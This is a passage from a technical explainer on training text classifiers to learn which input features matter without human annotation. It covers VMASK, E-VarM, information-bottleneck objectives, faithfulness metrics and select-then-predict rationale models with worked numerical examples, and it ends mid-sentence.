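# Training models to focus on important features learned without human annotation

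## What does it mean for a model to learn which features matter?

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review, or a digit to a picture of handwriting. It learns from labelled examples, which give the right answer for each input but don't mark the words or pixels that justify it. Some training methods use the same labels to teach the model to find those parts and rely on them. The usual aim is to make the model's decisions easier to explain.

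*Learning Variational Word Masks to Improve the Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Chen and Ji, 2020) illustrates the aim with two neural text classifiers of similar design. Both correctly label "An exceedingly clever piece of cinema" as positive. Chen and Ji applied LIME, an explanation method that runs the classifier on many altered copies of the input, fits a simple model to the outputs, and takes each word's score from that model. "Clever" is among the three highest-scoring words for only one of the classifiers. A different explanation method showed the same contrast for "gimmicky" in a second sentence, "It becomes gimmicky instead of compelling".

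Two sentences are only an illustration. If LIME's list leaves out "clever", the classifier may have used other words, or LIME may have described the classifier badly. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) warn that people cannot confidently tell a faulty explanation from a flawed model by looking at the result. Chen and Ji attribute the difference in explanations to the classifiers, and so treat it as something training can change.

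### Features, masks and importance scores

A feature is one unit of the input, such as a word, an image patch or a table column. A mask is a set of numbers, one per feature, that keeps, weakens or removes each feature before the model uses it. In a text classifier, each number in the mask can multiply one word's embedding, the row of numbers that represents the word inside the network. A value of 1 leaves the embedding unchanged, 0.5 halves it and 0 erases it.

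Importance scores can be global or local. A global score for a word or column is the same in every input, so "clever" would score as highly in "too clever by half" as in praise of a film. A local score is for a feature in one input. Global scores are easy to inspect because a single list covers the whole model, but using them means assuming that a feature matters equally in every input. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) objected that in nonlinear models many features matter only in the context of specific examples. For instance, the pixels in one corner of a photograph may show a face in one picture and sky in the next.

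An attribution is a local score that a separate explanation method computes for a model after training. The simplest method deletes one word and measures how much the probability of the predicted class falls. *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification* (Nguyen, 2018) compares this method with LIME and with gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the input changed very slightly. SHAP, also common, averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of the other features. None of these methods alters the model, whereas a mask changes what the model computes, and a mask value of zero removes the word from the input.

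Attention weights are the numbers with which a neural network weighs parts of its input when combining them. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on three words, the network adds 70% of the first word's vector to 20% of the second's and 10% of the third's. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) note in *ERASER*, a benchmark for models that give reasons for their predictions, that these weights are probably hard to read as importance scores because earlier parts of the network have already mixed information from other words into each vector. A weight of 0.7 on the vector for "clever" may therefore also apply to information from "exceedingly".

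### The alternative: marks from people

The older way to control what a model relies on is to have people mark the parts of the input it should use. A rationale is the part of an input given as the reason for a prediction, and a human rationale is the part that people marked as the reason for the label. DeYoung and colleagues trace this work to 2007, when researchers began to penalise text classifiers for deviating from the passages annotators had marked.

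Ross and colleagues applied a version of the idea to neural networks, but with marks on the features that should *not* matter. They added a penalty to the usual training objective.

loss = label error + λ₁ · Σ (A · g)² + λ₂ · Σ θ²

A is 1 for each marked feature and 0 for the rest. The gradient g measures how much the model's log-probabilities, summed over all classes, change when a feature changes slightly. The gradient penalty applies only where A is 1, where training pushes the gradient towards zero and the model becomes insensitive to the feature. The last term is a standard penalty that keeps the model's parameters θ small, and the two λ values set the weight of each penalty. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink gradients on irrelevant features rather than enlarge them on relevant ones, because a confident model often has small gradients even on the features it uses, and nobody knows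 beforehand how large those gradients should be.

The obvious reason to avoid such marks is the time they take to make. Yelp, one of the review collections that Chen and Ji used, has 500,000 training examples, and marking them all at a minute each would take more than 8,000 hours. However, DeYoung and colleagues cite findings that, for some tasks, annotators who are already choosing a label can mark their reasons with little extra effort. Marking a small share of the examples can also be enough. On one artificial dataset, Ross and colleagues could change which rule their network used by marking only 50 examples, 0.2% of the data, as long as every training batch included marked examples. But this method requires someone to know which rule is unwanted, and for many tasks nobody knows that.

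Another reason to learn important features without human annotation is that the parts of a text people mark as important, called rationales, may not be the ones a model can use best. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) trained four small language models on six datasets with an extra loss term that pulled attention weights towards human rationales. This improved one of the models, BERT, on texts from topics outside its training set, but the results were inconsistent across tasks and models.

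When no one annotates the features, the labels alone may not determine which ones matter. Another experiment by Ross and colleagues illustrates this with images of five by five pixels. In one class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three pixels at the top middle all differ in colour; in the other class, neither rule holds. Either rule alone predicts the label perfectly, but the network learned the corner rule every time the researchers restarted training. The trained model therefore ignored the top-middle pixels, even though they mattered for the task. A method that learns importance from labels has no basis for choosing the rule that a person would find more sensible.

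### Three uses of learned importance

After estimating which features matter, a method still has to make the model rely on them. One option is to filter the input with a mask, in both training and use, so that the removed parts never reach the model. In a select-then-predict model, a selector picks the rationale, and a predictor receives only that rationale and predicts the label. (Many papers call the selector a generator; DeYoung and colleagues call the two parts encoder and decoder.) Because anyone can see which words reached the predictor, DeYoung and colleagues regard such selections as faithful by construction, on the assumption that the two parts are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue more cautiously in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that any claim of built-in interpretability needs the same testing as other explanations. Another drawback of filtering is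 that if the selector drops a word the task needs, the predictor cannot recover it.

Alternatively, training can keep the whole input and penalise reliance on unimportant features. The objective of Ross and colleagues has this form, and a method without human marks can fill A from learned scores. Ross and colleagues preferred a soft penalty to outright removal because even human marks may be imprecise, and the model can still use a wrongly marked feature when the labels strongly favour it. For the same reason, a penalty does not prove that the model has stopped using a feature.

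People can also change a trained model's attention weights at run time. Suppose three passages have weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the first contains the answer to a question. Multiplying the first weight by four gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and rescaling the weights to add up to one gives 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. Every passage remains available, but the first now contributes most at that step. The model's parameters don't change, so the effect lasts only as long as someone keeps applying the adjustment.

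### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used to make its prediction. Plausibility is how well the explanation agrees with what people consider a good reason, and an explanation can have either property without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility as being convincing, regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful.

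Explanations can be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote. It learns to produce the kind of reasons a person would give for the model's decision, but those reasons are not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the decision.

Decoy MNIST, a dataset that Ross and colleagues built, shows the opposite case. It consists of pictures of handwritten digits with a small grey square added in a randomly chosen corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. The network had learned to rely on the square, so its accuracy was 99.6% in training but only 55% in the test, compared with 96% for the same network on ordinary test pictures. Both LIME and gradients revealed this, in one case by highlighting the square when the network mistook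 a 7 for a 3. That explanation describes the network accurately, but no one would accept it as a reason for calling a digit a 3.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of explanations measure only plausibility. They say the same of experiments in which people use explanations to perform a task. For example, a system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights don't describe how the system reached its answer.

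The features that people consider important can differ from those that most affect a model's prediction. DeYoung and colleagues ranked the words in film reviews by attention weight and by LIME score for the same model. The attention ranking agreed better with human rationales, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and a random ranking scored 0.259. But removing the top-ranked words lowered the model's confidence more under the LIME ranking, by an average of 0.187 against 0.129 for attention. Researchers disagree about whether learned importance should match human judgement at all.

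### Mutual information and KL divergence

Many methods that learn importance from labels need to measure how much information a feature gives about the label. Mutual information measures this as the average amount by which knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the label.

I(Z; Y) = Σ p(z, y) · log₂ ( p(z, y) / ( p(z) · p(y) ) )

The sum runs over all combinations of values, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Suppose 100 reviews are half positive and half negative, and a word appears in 40 of the positive ones and 10 of the negative ones. The combinations "word and positive" and "no word and negative" each have probability 0.4, and the other two each have 0.1. If word and label were unrelated, all four would have probability 0.25. The formula gives 0.8 · log₂(1.6) + 0.2 · log₂(0.4), or about 0.28 bits of the 1 bit needed to determine the label. A word that appeared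 in 25 positive and 25 negative reviews would give 0 bits.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, measures how far one probability distribution q lies from another, p.

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) · log₂ ( q(z) / p(z) )

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. If a mask keeps a word with probability 0.9 and the reference value is 0.5, the divergence is 0.9 · log₂(1.8) + 0.1 · log₂(0.2), or about 0.53 bits. Swapping the two distributions changes the result to about 0.74 bits. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent.

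The information bottleneck combines these quantities into a training objective that keeps what predicts the label and discards other information about the input. With X for the input, Z for what remains after the mask and Y for the label, training maximises

I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X)

Without the second term, the mask could keep everything. The number β sets how heavily each bit that passes through is penalized. I(Z; X) is usually hard to compute, so Chen and Ji, whose method learns one mask value per word, replace it with the KL divergence between their mask and a reference that keeps each word with probability 0.5. This divergence is easy to calculate and is never smaller than I(Z; X).

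### How to measure the result

Most tests of faithfulness change the input and record how the output changes. Suppose a hypothetical classifier gives "An exceedingly clever piece of cinema" a 0.95 probability of being positive, and an explanation ranks "clever" as the most important word and "exceedingly" as the second.

The deletion score, which papers call AOPC (area over the perturbation curve), is the average fall in the predicted class's probability as the top-ranked features are removed. Without "clever" the probability is 0.60, and without both words it is 0.40, so the falls from the original value are 0.35 and 0.55. Nguyen adds the falls and divides by K + 1, where K is the number of removals:

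(0.35 + 0.55) / 3 = 0.30

The divisor includes an extra one to account for the starting point, where nothing is missing and the fall is zero. A model's score is the average over all test inputs, and higher is better. Chen and Ji print it as a percentage, so 0.30 would appear as 30.

Nguyen tested explanations of a simple linear model, whose word contributions can be calculated exactly. With ten removals per film review, the true ranking scored 0.372, LIME scored 0.369, and a random ranking scored 0.007. The idea behind the score comes from image recognition. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) describes a test that destroys image regions one after another, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least relevant, and measures the gap between the two curves, which is wide when the explanation is good.

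Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the entire rationale is removed. For "exceedingly clever" it is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55, and higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when *only* the rationale is kept. If the two words alone give 0.90, sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and lower is better, despite the name. Sufficiency can also be negative. Kamp and colleagues show a film review in which the words "the greatest family-oriented" alone gave a higher probability of positive sentiment than the full text, because the remaining words lowered it.

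A rationale can do well on one of these measures and badly on the other. For example, a model might give a probability of 0.96 for a review that contains both "brilliant" and "wonderful". If "brilliant" alone gives 0.94, its sufficiency is 0.02, which is very good. If the review without "brilliant" still gives 0.93 because of "wonderful", the comprehensiveness of "brilliant" is 0.03, which is poor. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that the two measures can even rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Both measures, like the deletion score, also depend on how the model handles broken sentences that it may never have seen in training.

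Post-hoc accuracy compares predicted labels instead of probabilities. It measures how often the model predicts the same label from its top-ranked features alone as from the whole input.

post-hoc accuracy = inputs with an unchanged label / all inputs

Suppose a model receives only the two top-ranked words of each of 200 reviews. If it keeps its original label for 164 of them, the post-hoc accuracy for two words is 0.82. A poor classifier can score highly because the new labels are compared with the model's original labels, whether or not those were correct.

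Overlap F1 belongs to plausibility, since it compares the selected features with a human rationale. Suppose people marked 10 words, the model selected 8, and 6 words are in both sets. Precision, the share of the model's selection that people also marked, is 6/8 = 0.75. Recall, the share of the human rationale that the model found, is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is their harmonic mean:

2 · 0.75 · 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67

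People do not reach 1 on this scale either. DeYoung and colleagues compared individual annotators with the majority and found an average F1 of 0.80 on film reviews and 0.62 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. A model that scored 0.67 would be well below the human average on the reviews but slightly above it on BoolQ.

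## How can a model learn one importance score for each word?

Variational word masks (VMASK), a method Chen and Ji introduced in 2020, learns one importance score for each word in a classifier's vocabulary. It adds a single layer to an existing text classifier, directly after the word embeddings, and trains this layer together with the classifier on the task labels. A word's score is the probability that the layer keeps it. VMASK is a simple example of learning importance scores from labels alone, though Chen and Ji tested it on models that are small by today's standards.

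### A random mask on every word

During training, the mask layer draws a 0 or a 1 for each word in a text and multiplies the word's embedding by it.

Z = R ⊙ x

Here x is the sequence of embeddings, R is the sequence of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies each embedding by the matching number in R. If the layer draws 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 for "An exceedingly clever piece of cinema", the classifier receives only "clever", "piece" and "cinema", and has to predict "positive" from those. The draw is different at the next training step. Predictions tend to be worse when the draw leaves out "clever", so training raises the probability of keeping that word.

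A one-layer network takes a word's embedding and outputs its keep-probability, a number between 0 and 1. The network does not use the neighbouring words or the word's position, so "clever" has the same keep-probability in every text. Each draw is also independent, so keeping "not" has no effect on the chance of keeping "good".

Chen and Ji compare the layer to word dropout, a common training technique that deletes random words so that a model doesn't depend too much on any one of them. Word dropout uses the same deletion rate for all words, while VMASK learns a separate rate for each.

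### From mutual information to a trainable objective

The mask should maximise the information-bottleneck objective, I(Z; Y) − β · I(Z; X). Nobody can calculate either term exactly for a realistic text classifier, because both depend on the probabilities of all possible texts. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced both terms with bounds that a neural network can optimise, and Chen and Ji adapted the derivation. The bounds are called "variational" because they use a simpler or trainable distribution in place of an unknown one.

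The information about the label has a lower bound:

I(Z; Y) ≥ H(Y) + average of log p(y | z)

p(y | z) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label given the masked text. H(Y) is the entropy of the labels, which measures how uncertain the label is before the text is seen. This entropy depends only on the data, so training can ignore it and use the ordinary classification objective on masked text.

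The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the classifier's. In the earlier example, a word that appears in 40 of 50 positive reviews and 10 of 50 negative ones provides 0.28 bits of information about the label. A classifier that assigns the more likely label its true probability of 0.8 reaches a bound of 0.28 bits, while an overconfident classifier that assigns it 0.9 reaches only 0.21.

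The information about the input has an upper bound:

I(Z; X) ≤ average of KL( q(z | x) ‖ p₀(z) )

Here q(z | x) is the distribution of masked texts that one input can produce, and p₀(z) is a reference distribution that must be the same for all inputs. The result would be exact if p₀(z) were the overall distribution of masked texts, and any other reference makes it larger.

Chen and Ji then rewrite this divergence in terms of the mask R instead of the masked text Z. They compare each word's keep-probability with a reference of 0.5, and training maximises

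average of log p(y | R, x) − β · Σ KL( pₜ ‖ 0.5 )

where pₜ is the keep-probability of word t and the sum runs over the words in the text. The new penalty is no longer an upper bound on I(Z; X), although Chen and Ji present it as one. Suppose that every text is a single word, either "good" or "bad" with equal frequency, and that the mask keeps both with probability 0.5. The mask matches its reference, so the penalty is zero. Yet the classifier sees the word half of the time, so I(Z; X) is 0.5 bits. The penalty limits only what the pattern of zeros and ones reveals about the text, and the words that pass through the mask can reveal much more.

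The choice of β also matters. Alemi and colleagues trained a network with a different kind of bottleneck on pictures of handwritten digits. With a good value of β, its error rate was 1.13%, compared with 1.38% for an ordinary network. When β exceeded about 0.01, the error rate rose sharply because Z held less than 3.3 bits, too few to distinguish ten digits. In VMASK, all keep-probabilities may also settle at the reference value and stay there. Chen and Ji tune β and gradually increase the weight of the penalty during training.

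### Training through a random choice

Neural networks learn from gradients, which require that a small change in a parameter causes a small change in the output. A random draw of 0 or 1 provides no gradient, because it usually stays the same when the probability of keeping a word rises slightly, say from 0.880 to 0.881. Averaging over all possible masks would avoid the problem, but a 20-word text has more than a million masks, and the film reviews in one of Chen and Ji's datasets average 268 words.

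An older technique, the score-function estimator, makes draws more likely after they lead to good predictions. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, point out that its gradients vary widely between draws, which slows learning. They replaced the hard choice with a smooth approximation, and Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, found the same approximation independently. VMASK uses it for the mask. For a choice between 0 and 1, it amounts to

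r = sigmoid( ( log( p / (1 − p) ) + log( u / (1 − u) ) ) / τ )

The function sigmoid(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The random number u lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on p, so r changes smoothly when p changes. The setting τ, called the temperature, controls how close r comes to 0 or 1.

If p = 0.88 and u = 0.3, the two logarithms are 1.99 and −0.85, which sum to about 1.15. The mask value r is then 0.91 with τ = 0.5, almost exactly 1 with τ = 0.1, and 0.56 with τ = 5. Rounding r to the nearest whole number gives 1 whenever u is above 0.12, which happens 88% of the time, so the formula preserves the keep-probability.

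Jang and colleagues describe a trade-off in choosing the temperature. A low temperature gives values near 0 and 1 but makes the gradients vary a lot, while a high temperature makes the gradients steadier but moves the values away from 0 and 1. They start with a high temperature and lower it during training. Maddison and colleagues note that the gradients remain biased because they are computed for the smoothed problem rather than the original one.

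After training, the mask layer stops masking at random and multiplies each embedding by its keep-probability, so the same text always gets the same prediction. This only approximates the average prediction over many random masks, because averaging the embeddings first generally gives a different result.

### Why useless words get a score of 0.5

A penalty on information might be expected to push useless words towards zero, but with a reference of 0.5 it pushes them towards 0.5. For a single word, and with natural logarithms, the divergence is

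KL( p ‖ 0.5 ) = log 2 − H(p), with H(p) = −p · log p − (1 − p) · log(1 − p)

H(p), the entropy of the mask, is highest at p = 0.5. Since log 2 is a constant, penalising the divergence has the same effect as rewarding entropy, and Chen and Ji's final objective contains the term +β · H.

A simplified calculation shows how far a useful word moves away from 0.5. The calculation is not Chen and Ji's own, but follows from their objective. Suppose that keeping a word raises the expected log-likelihood of the correct label by d, regardless of which other words remain. The part of the objective that depends on this word is then

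p · d + β · H(p)

Its slope is d − β · log( p / (1 − p) ), which is zero at

p = sigmoid( d / β )

With another reference value π, the best keep-probability is sigmoid( d / β + log( π / (1 − π) ) ). The table gives the results for β = 0.1. A value of d = 0.2 could mean that the word raises the probability of the correct label from 0.50 to 0.61.

| Effect of keeping the word (d) | Keep-probability, reference 0.5 | Keep-probability, reference 0.1 |
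|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (harmful) | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0 (useless) | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 (useful) | 0.88 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 (very useful) | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The words rank in the same order under both references, but the choice of reference changes how much of each word the classifier receives and how a person should read the scores. With a reference of 0.5, a score near zero means the word is harmful, not just unimportant. The low reference removes most of the useless words, but it also removes a moderately useful word more than half the time.

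Chen and Ji plotted the word scores that an LSTM, a network that reads words in order, had learned from Yelp reviews. The ten highest-scoring words all scored above 0.8, including rare ones such as "funnest" and "craveable", while the ten most frequent words all scored around 0.5. Across all their models and datasets, the correlation between a word's frequency and its score was between −0.08 and 0.03, so the scores do not simply reflect how common or rare a word is.

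In a later paper, *Adversarial Training for Improving Model Robustness?*, Chen and Ji (2022) likewise say that the entropy term pushes the scores of most irrelevant words close to 0.5. They also report that all masks ended near 1 when they set β to zero, which is what the formula gives for any word that helps even slightly.

The model still receives a word with a score of 0.5. During training, the word is present in about half of the draws. After training, its embedding is halved, which later layers can partly compensate for. So a score of 0.5 for "the" does not show that the classifier ignores "the". The word may also be useful, because a word that helps in some texts and harms in others can have an average effect of zero.

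### Results on seven datasets

Chen and Ji tested three classifiers: an LSTM; a convolutional network (CNN), which scans short runs of words; and BERT, a language model that combines words by attention and was already trained on a large body of text. The seven datasets were IMDB reviews; Yelp reviews; film-review sentences labeled with five grades of sentiment (SST-1) or two (SST-2); AG News, with four topics; TREC, with six types of question; and Subj, which separates subjective from objective sentences. They compared VMASK with ordinary training, a standard penalty on large parameters, and two explanation methods, L2X and IBA, which they had adapted to work as mask layers.

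VMASK had the highest accuracy in all 21 combinations of classifier and dataset, but some gains were very small. BERT rose from 91.80% to 93.04% on IMDB, or about 310 more correct answers on 25,000 test reviews. On SST-2 it rose from 92.25% to 92.26%, a difference of less than one review. The largest gain over ordinary training was for the CNN on SST-1, from 46.32% to 48.92%. On that task's validation examples, which are used to tune settings, the CNN's accuracy was slightly lower with VMASK than with ordinary training, at 44.78% against 45.09%. The paper reports one accuracy for each setting and doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. Some of BERT's gain may also come from extra training, because Chen and Ji first adapted BERT to each task and then trained it further with the mask layer.

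To test whether the classifiers had become easier to explain, Chen and Ji applied LIME and SampleShapley, a sampling method related to SHAP, and calculated the deletion score for the five words each method ranked highest. VMASK raised the score in 39 of 42 comparisons. For example, the LIME score for BERT on SST-2 rose from 35.89 to 46.87. One exception was the CNN on TREC, whose LIME score fell from 15.28 to 14.81. TREC questions average only ten words, and Chen and Ji suggest that deleting five may remove every informative word for either model. These comparisons assume that deletion scores from different models measure the same thing, which is open to dispute.

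Post-hoc accuracy tests the learned scores more directly. For the CNN and the LSTM, the two highest-scoring words of a text were enough to reproduce about 80% of the predictions, even on IMDB. On a balanced dataset with two classes, random labels would match about half. BERT scored lower, which Chen and Ji say is probably because it uses more of the context. VMASK was compared only with classifiers that used IBA's masks, so the results do not show whether its predictions depend on fewer words than an ordinary classifier's.

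The paper does not compare its word scores with human rationales. As evidence that the words make sense to people, it gives only example sentences and lists of top-scoring words, such as "encyclopedia" and "spaceport" for news topics. A few sensible words at the top of the list are weak evidence about the rest of a vocabulary of tens of thousands.

### Words with similar meanings, and words that belong together

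The scores come from embeddings, so words with similar embeddings tend to get similar scores. But synonyms can still get very different scores. Chen and Ji's 2022 paper illustrates this with a classifier that keeps "fantastic" and masks "marvelous". If "marvelous" replaces "fantastic", the classifier is left with neutral words such as "movie" and makes a mistake.

Their remedy, called FLAT, trains the classifier on texts in which an attack program has swapped words for synonyms to cause errors. It also penalises the difference between the importance scores of each original word and its replacement. An LSTM on SST-2 classified 17.76% of attacked test sentences correctly with this penalty and 9.99% without it. Both figures come from single training runs. Differences of a few points may be noise, because FLAT with the score penalty and β both at zero should behave like ordinary training on altered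 texts, yet the two scored 8.35% and 12.36%.

VMASK also has a weakness when words depend on each other, because it draws each word's mask independently. In "not good", for example, it often keeps only one of the two words. *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (2021) addresses this for explanations of existing models. It sorts the words of two sentences into groups and keeps or removes each group as a whole. According to the paper, earlier methods with separate word masks, including VMASK, selected important words but did not try to keep correlated words together.

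### The same score in every context

The most serious limit of a global score is that it ignores context. Suppose a word raises the log-likelihood by 0.3 in half of the texts that contain it and lowers it by 0.1 in the other half. With β = 0.1, separate scores for the two halves would be 0.95 and 0.27. A single score is based on the average effect of 0.1, so it is 0.73 everywhere, and the classifier receives too little of the word where it helps and too much where it harms.

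For some tasks, knowing which words a text contains helps very little in finding the answer. "Is Python faster than Java?" and "Is Java faster than Python?" are different questions, but their words are the same and so get the same scores. *E-VarM* (Ge, Hu and colleagues, 2022) retested VMASK with BERT on ten datasets, including three for such tasks. QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, QQP asks whether two questions mean the same, and CoLA asks whether a sentence is grammatical. These three had no test sets, so Ge and colleagues set aside 20% of the training examples for testing.

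VMASK lowered accuracy from 87.07% to 85.03% on QNLI, from 90.17% to 86.04% on QQP, and from 82.45% to 79.41% on CoLA. It matched or beat plain BERT on the seven sentiment, topic and subjectivity datasets, but the gains differed from those in the original paper. Accuracy rose by 0.31 points on IMDB, where Chen and Ji had found a gain of 1.24, and by 0.77 points on SST-2, where they had found almost none.

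Ge and colleagues attribute the losses to the position of the mask. Word embeddings contain little information about grammar or sentence meaning, so a network that reads only embeddings cannot choose well which words to keep for these tasks. Randomly removing words during training may also hurt performance. CoLA sentences average eight words. If each word is kept with probability 0.88, all eight remain in only 36% of draws, and in the rest the classifier has to judge the grammar of a sentence with missing words.

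### E-VarM: masks that depend on the whole text

E-VarM ("enhanced variational word masks") runs the complete text through BERT before choosing the mask. For each word, it joins the vectors from BERT's embedding layer and all later layers, and a small network converts them into the probability of keeping the word. The later layers' vectors contain information from the surrounding words, so the same word can get different scores in different sentences. BERT then predicts the label from the masked text. E-VarM therefore loses the single list of word scores that made VMASK easy to inspect.

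The information penalty is the same as in VMASK, with a reference of 0.5. Ge and colleagues say it makes the masks sparse, with more zeros, but their formula rewards entropy, which pushes keep-probabilities toward 0.5.

They also added a second training stage, because strong compression can make the model represent texts from different classes similarly. This stage uses contrastive training, which moves the model's internal vectors closer together for texts with the same label and farther apart for texts with different labels. It uses three versions of each text: the original, the masked text, and a copy of the original with a random selection of the rejected words removed. The mask network stays fixed in this stage, and training alternates between the two stages on every small batch of examples.

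The accuracies on the three difficult tasks show how much each change contributes.

| Training method | QNLI | QQP | CoLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BERT | 87.07 | 90.17 | 82.45 |
| VMASK | 85.03 | 86.04 | 79.41 |
| E-VarM masks, no contrastive stage | 86.00 | 87.21 | 80.19 |
| Contrastive training, no masks | 86.57 | 89.26 | 82.46 |
| Full E-VarM | 87.94 | 91.08 | 83.99 |

Without the contrastive stage, masks that depend on context scored below plain BERT on QNLI, QQP and CoLA. They closed about half of the gap between VMASK and plain BERT on QNLI, and little more than a quarter of it on QQP and CoLA. An existing contrastive method without masks did not improve on plain BERT either, apart from 0.01 points on CoLA. The improvement therefore seems to come from combining masks with contrastive training, and the contrastive stage accounts for most of the gain over VMASK. Training both stages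 at once performed poorly, reaching only 71.44% on QNLI and 69.70% on CoLA. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the contrastive objective interfering with the mask network.

They also tested masks based on only four of BERT's twelve layers at a time. On CoLA, the bottom four layers gave 81.36% and the top four gave 82.35%. On IMDB, the bottom four did better, with 92.34% compared to 91.73% for the top four. This fits their explanation, since sentiment depends more on individual words, but the differences are small. Masks based on all twelve layers did best on all ten datasets.

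To measure interpretability, Ge and colleagues calculated LIME deletion scores on 500 test examples per dataset, removing one, five or nine words. E-VarM scored higher than VMASK in 28 of 30 comparisons. With five words removed, E-VarM scored 21.04 to VMASK's 14.09 on QNLI and 17.83 to 13.02 on CoLA, but only 13.52 to 13.29 on IMDB. On Subj it scored lower, 13.14 to 13.75. E-VarM's post-hoc accuracy was also higher on almost all datasets. These comparisons don't include scores for plain BERT, so they don't show whether either method makes BERT easier to explain on QNLI, QQP or CoLA. Ge and colleagues also didn't compare the selected words with human rationales.

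The two papers' deletion scores differ even for the same method. For BERT with VMASK and five deletions, Chen and Ji report 36.16 on SST-1 and 46.87 on SST-2, while Ge and colleagues report 17.73 and 33.53. A score from one paper therefore cannot serve as a baseline for the other, though an improvement measured within one paper can still be meaningful.

### More recent approaches

Some newer methods still learn a mask but, like E-VarM, drop the single score per word. *What You Read is What You Classify* (2026) learns masks over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of each input to explain a classifier's decision. Unlike VMASK's, its objective also rewards near-uniform predictions over the classes when the classifier is given the *complement* of the mask, which exposes mainly the tokens that the mask would hide. If the classifier could still predict the label confidently from those tokens,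 the mask would have missed something important. Other terms in the objective control the mask's area and encourage neighbouring tokens to have similar mask values.

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) applies the information bottleneck inside the model and leaves the input unmasked. It trains image models with limits on the information that attention carries between parts of a picture. The paper cites work by Murphy and Bassett from 2023 and 2024 that measures the importance of each column in a table by restricting how much information about it the model receives. One score per feature suits tables better than text, because a column such as "age" records the same quantity in every row. However, the effect of age on a prediction can still depend on the other columns.

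## How can a model learn which parts of each input to read?

In a select-then-predict model, the selector reads the whole input and outputs a mask of zeros and ones, and the predictor receives only the features that the mask keeps. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) introduced this design for text in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, training both networks on the task labels alone. The selector can keep a word in one text and drop it in another, which VMASK's global scores do not allow. The design also removes unselected words completely, whereas VMASK only weakens them after training.

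### One network selects and the other predicts

Lei and colleagues used beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately, each out of five stars. One reviewer wrote "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" and gave appearance five stars. A model that predicts the appearance rating should select this phrase, even though the training data contain only the text and the rating.

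At each training step, the selector assigns every word a probability of being kept, which depends on the words before and after it. It then samples a mask from these probabilities, and the predictor estimates the rating from the words the mask keeps. Training uses the prediction error to update both networks. The predictor learns to estimate the rating more accurately from the words it received, and the selector learns to make masks that lead to low errors more likely.

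The ratings in these reviews tend to rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 63.5%, so praise of the taste also helps to predict the rating for appearance. Lei and colleagues therefore picked reviews in which the ratings diverged, which left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. These examples helped the selector find words about the right aspect without anyone marking words by hand.

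The simplest selector reads the text, then decides separately whether to keep each word. Lei and colleagues also built a version in which each decision depends on the earlier ones, so that keeping "not" can raise the chance of keeping "good". This version learned faster, but both ended with similar results.

### What the guarantee covers

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu et al., 2025) describes the main advantage of the design as "certification of exclusion", meaning that unselected parts of the input cannot contribute to the prediction. Suppose a selector keeps only "bored me" from "I expected a brilliant film, but it bored me". If "brilliant" changes to "terrible" and the mask stays the same, the predictor receives the same input and gives the same answer.

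The guarantee applies only to the predictor. The selector also reads "brilliant", so replacing that word may change the mask and therefore the prediction. To leave "brilliant" out, the selector had to infer that the word describes an expectation and not the film, and the rationale does not show how. A selector can even infer the label itself and pass it to the predictor through its choice of words, a failure known as collusion or encoding.

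The pattern of gaps can also carry information. *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) replaces each unselected feature with a vector of zeros and adds information about positions afterwards, so the predictor receives the locations of the gaps but not the features that were removed. The rationale also doesn't show which of the selected words the predictor relied on.

### The penalties for length and gaps

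If the selector's only aim were a good prediction, it could keep every word, and the model would become an ordinary classifier. Lei and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the prediction error:

cost = (prediction − label)² + λ₁ · Σ zₜ + λ₂ · Σ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here zₜ is 1 if the selector keeps word t and 0 if not. The first penalty counts the selected words. The second counts how often the mask changes between neighbouring words, so it favours connected phrases over scattered words.

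The weight λ₁ does not specify how much text the selector will keep, so researchers have to try several values. Many later models use a target share s instead, as in the version that Liu and colleagues use:

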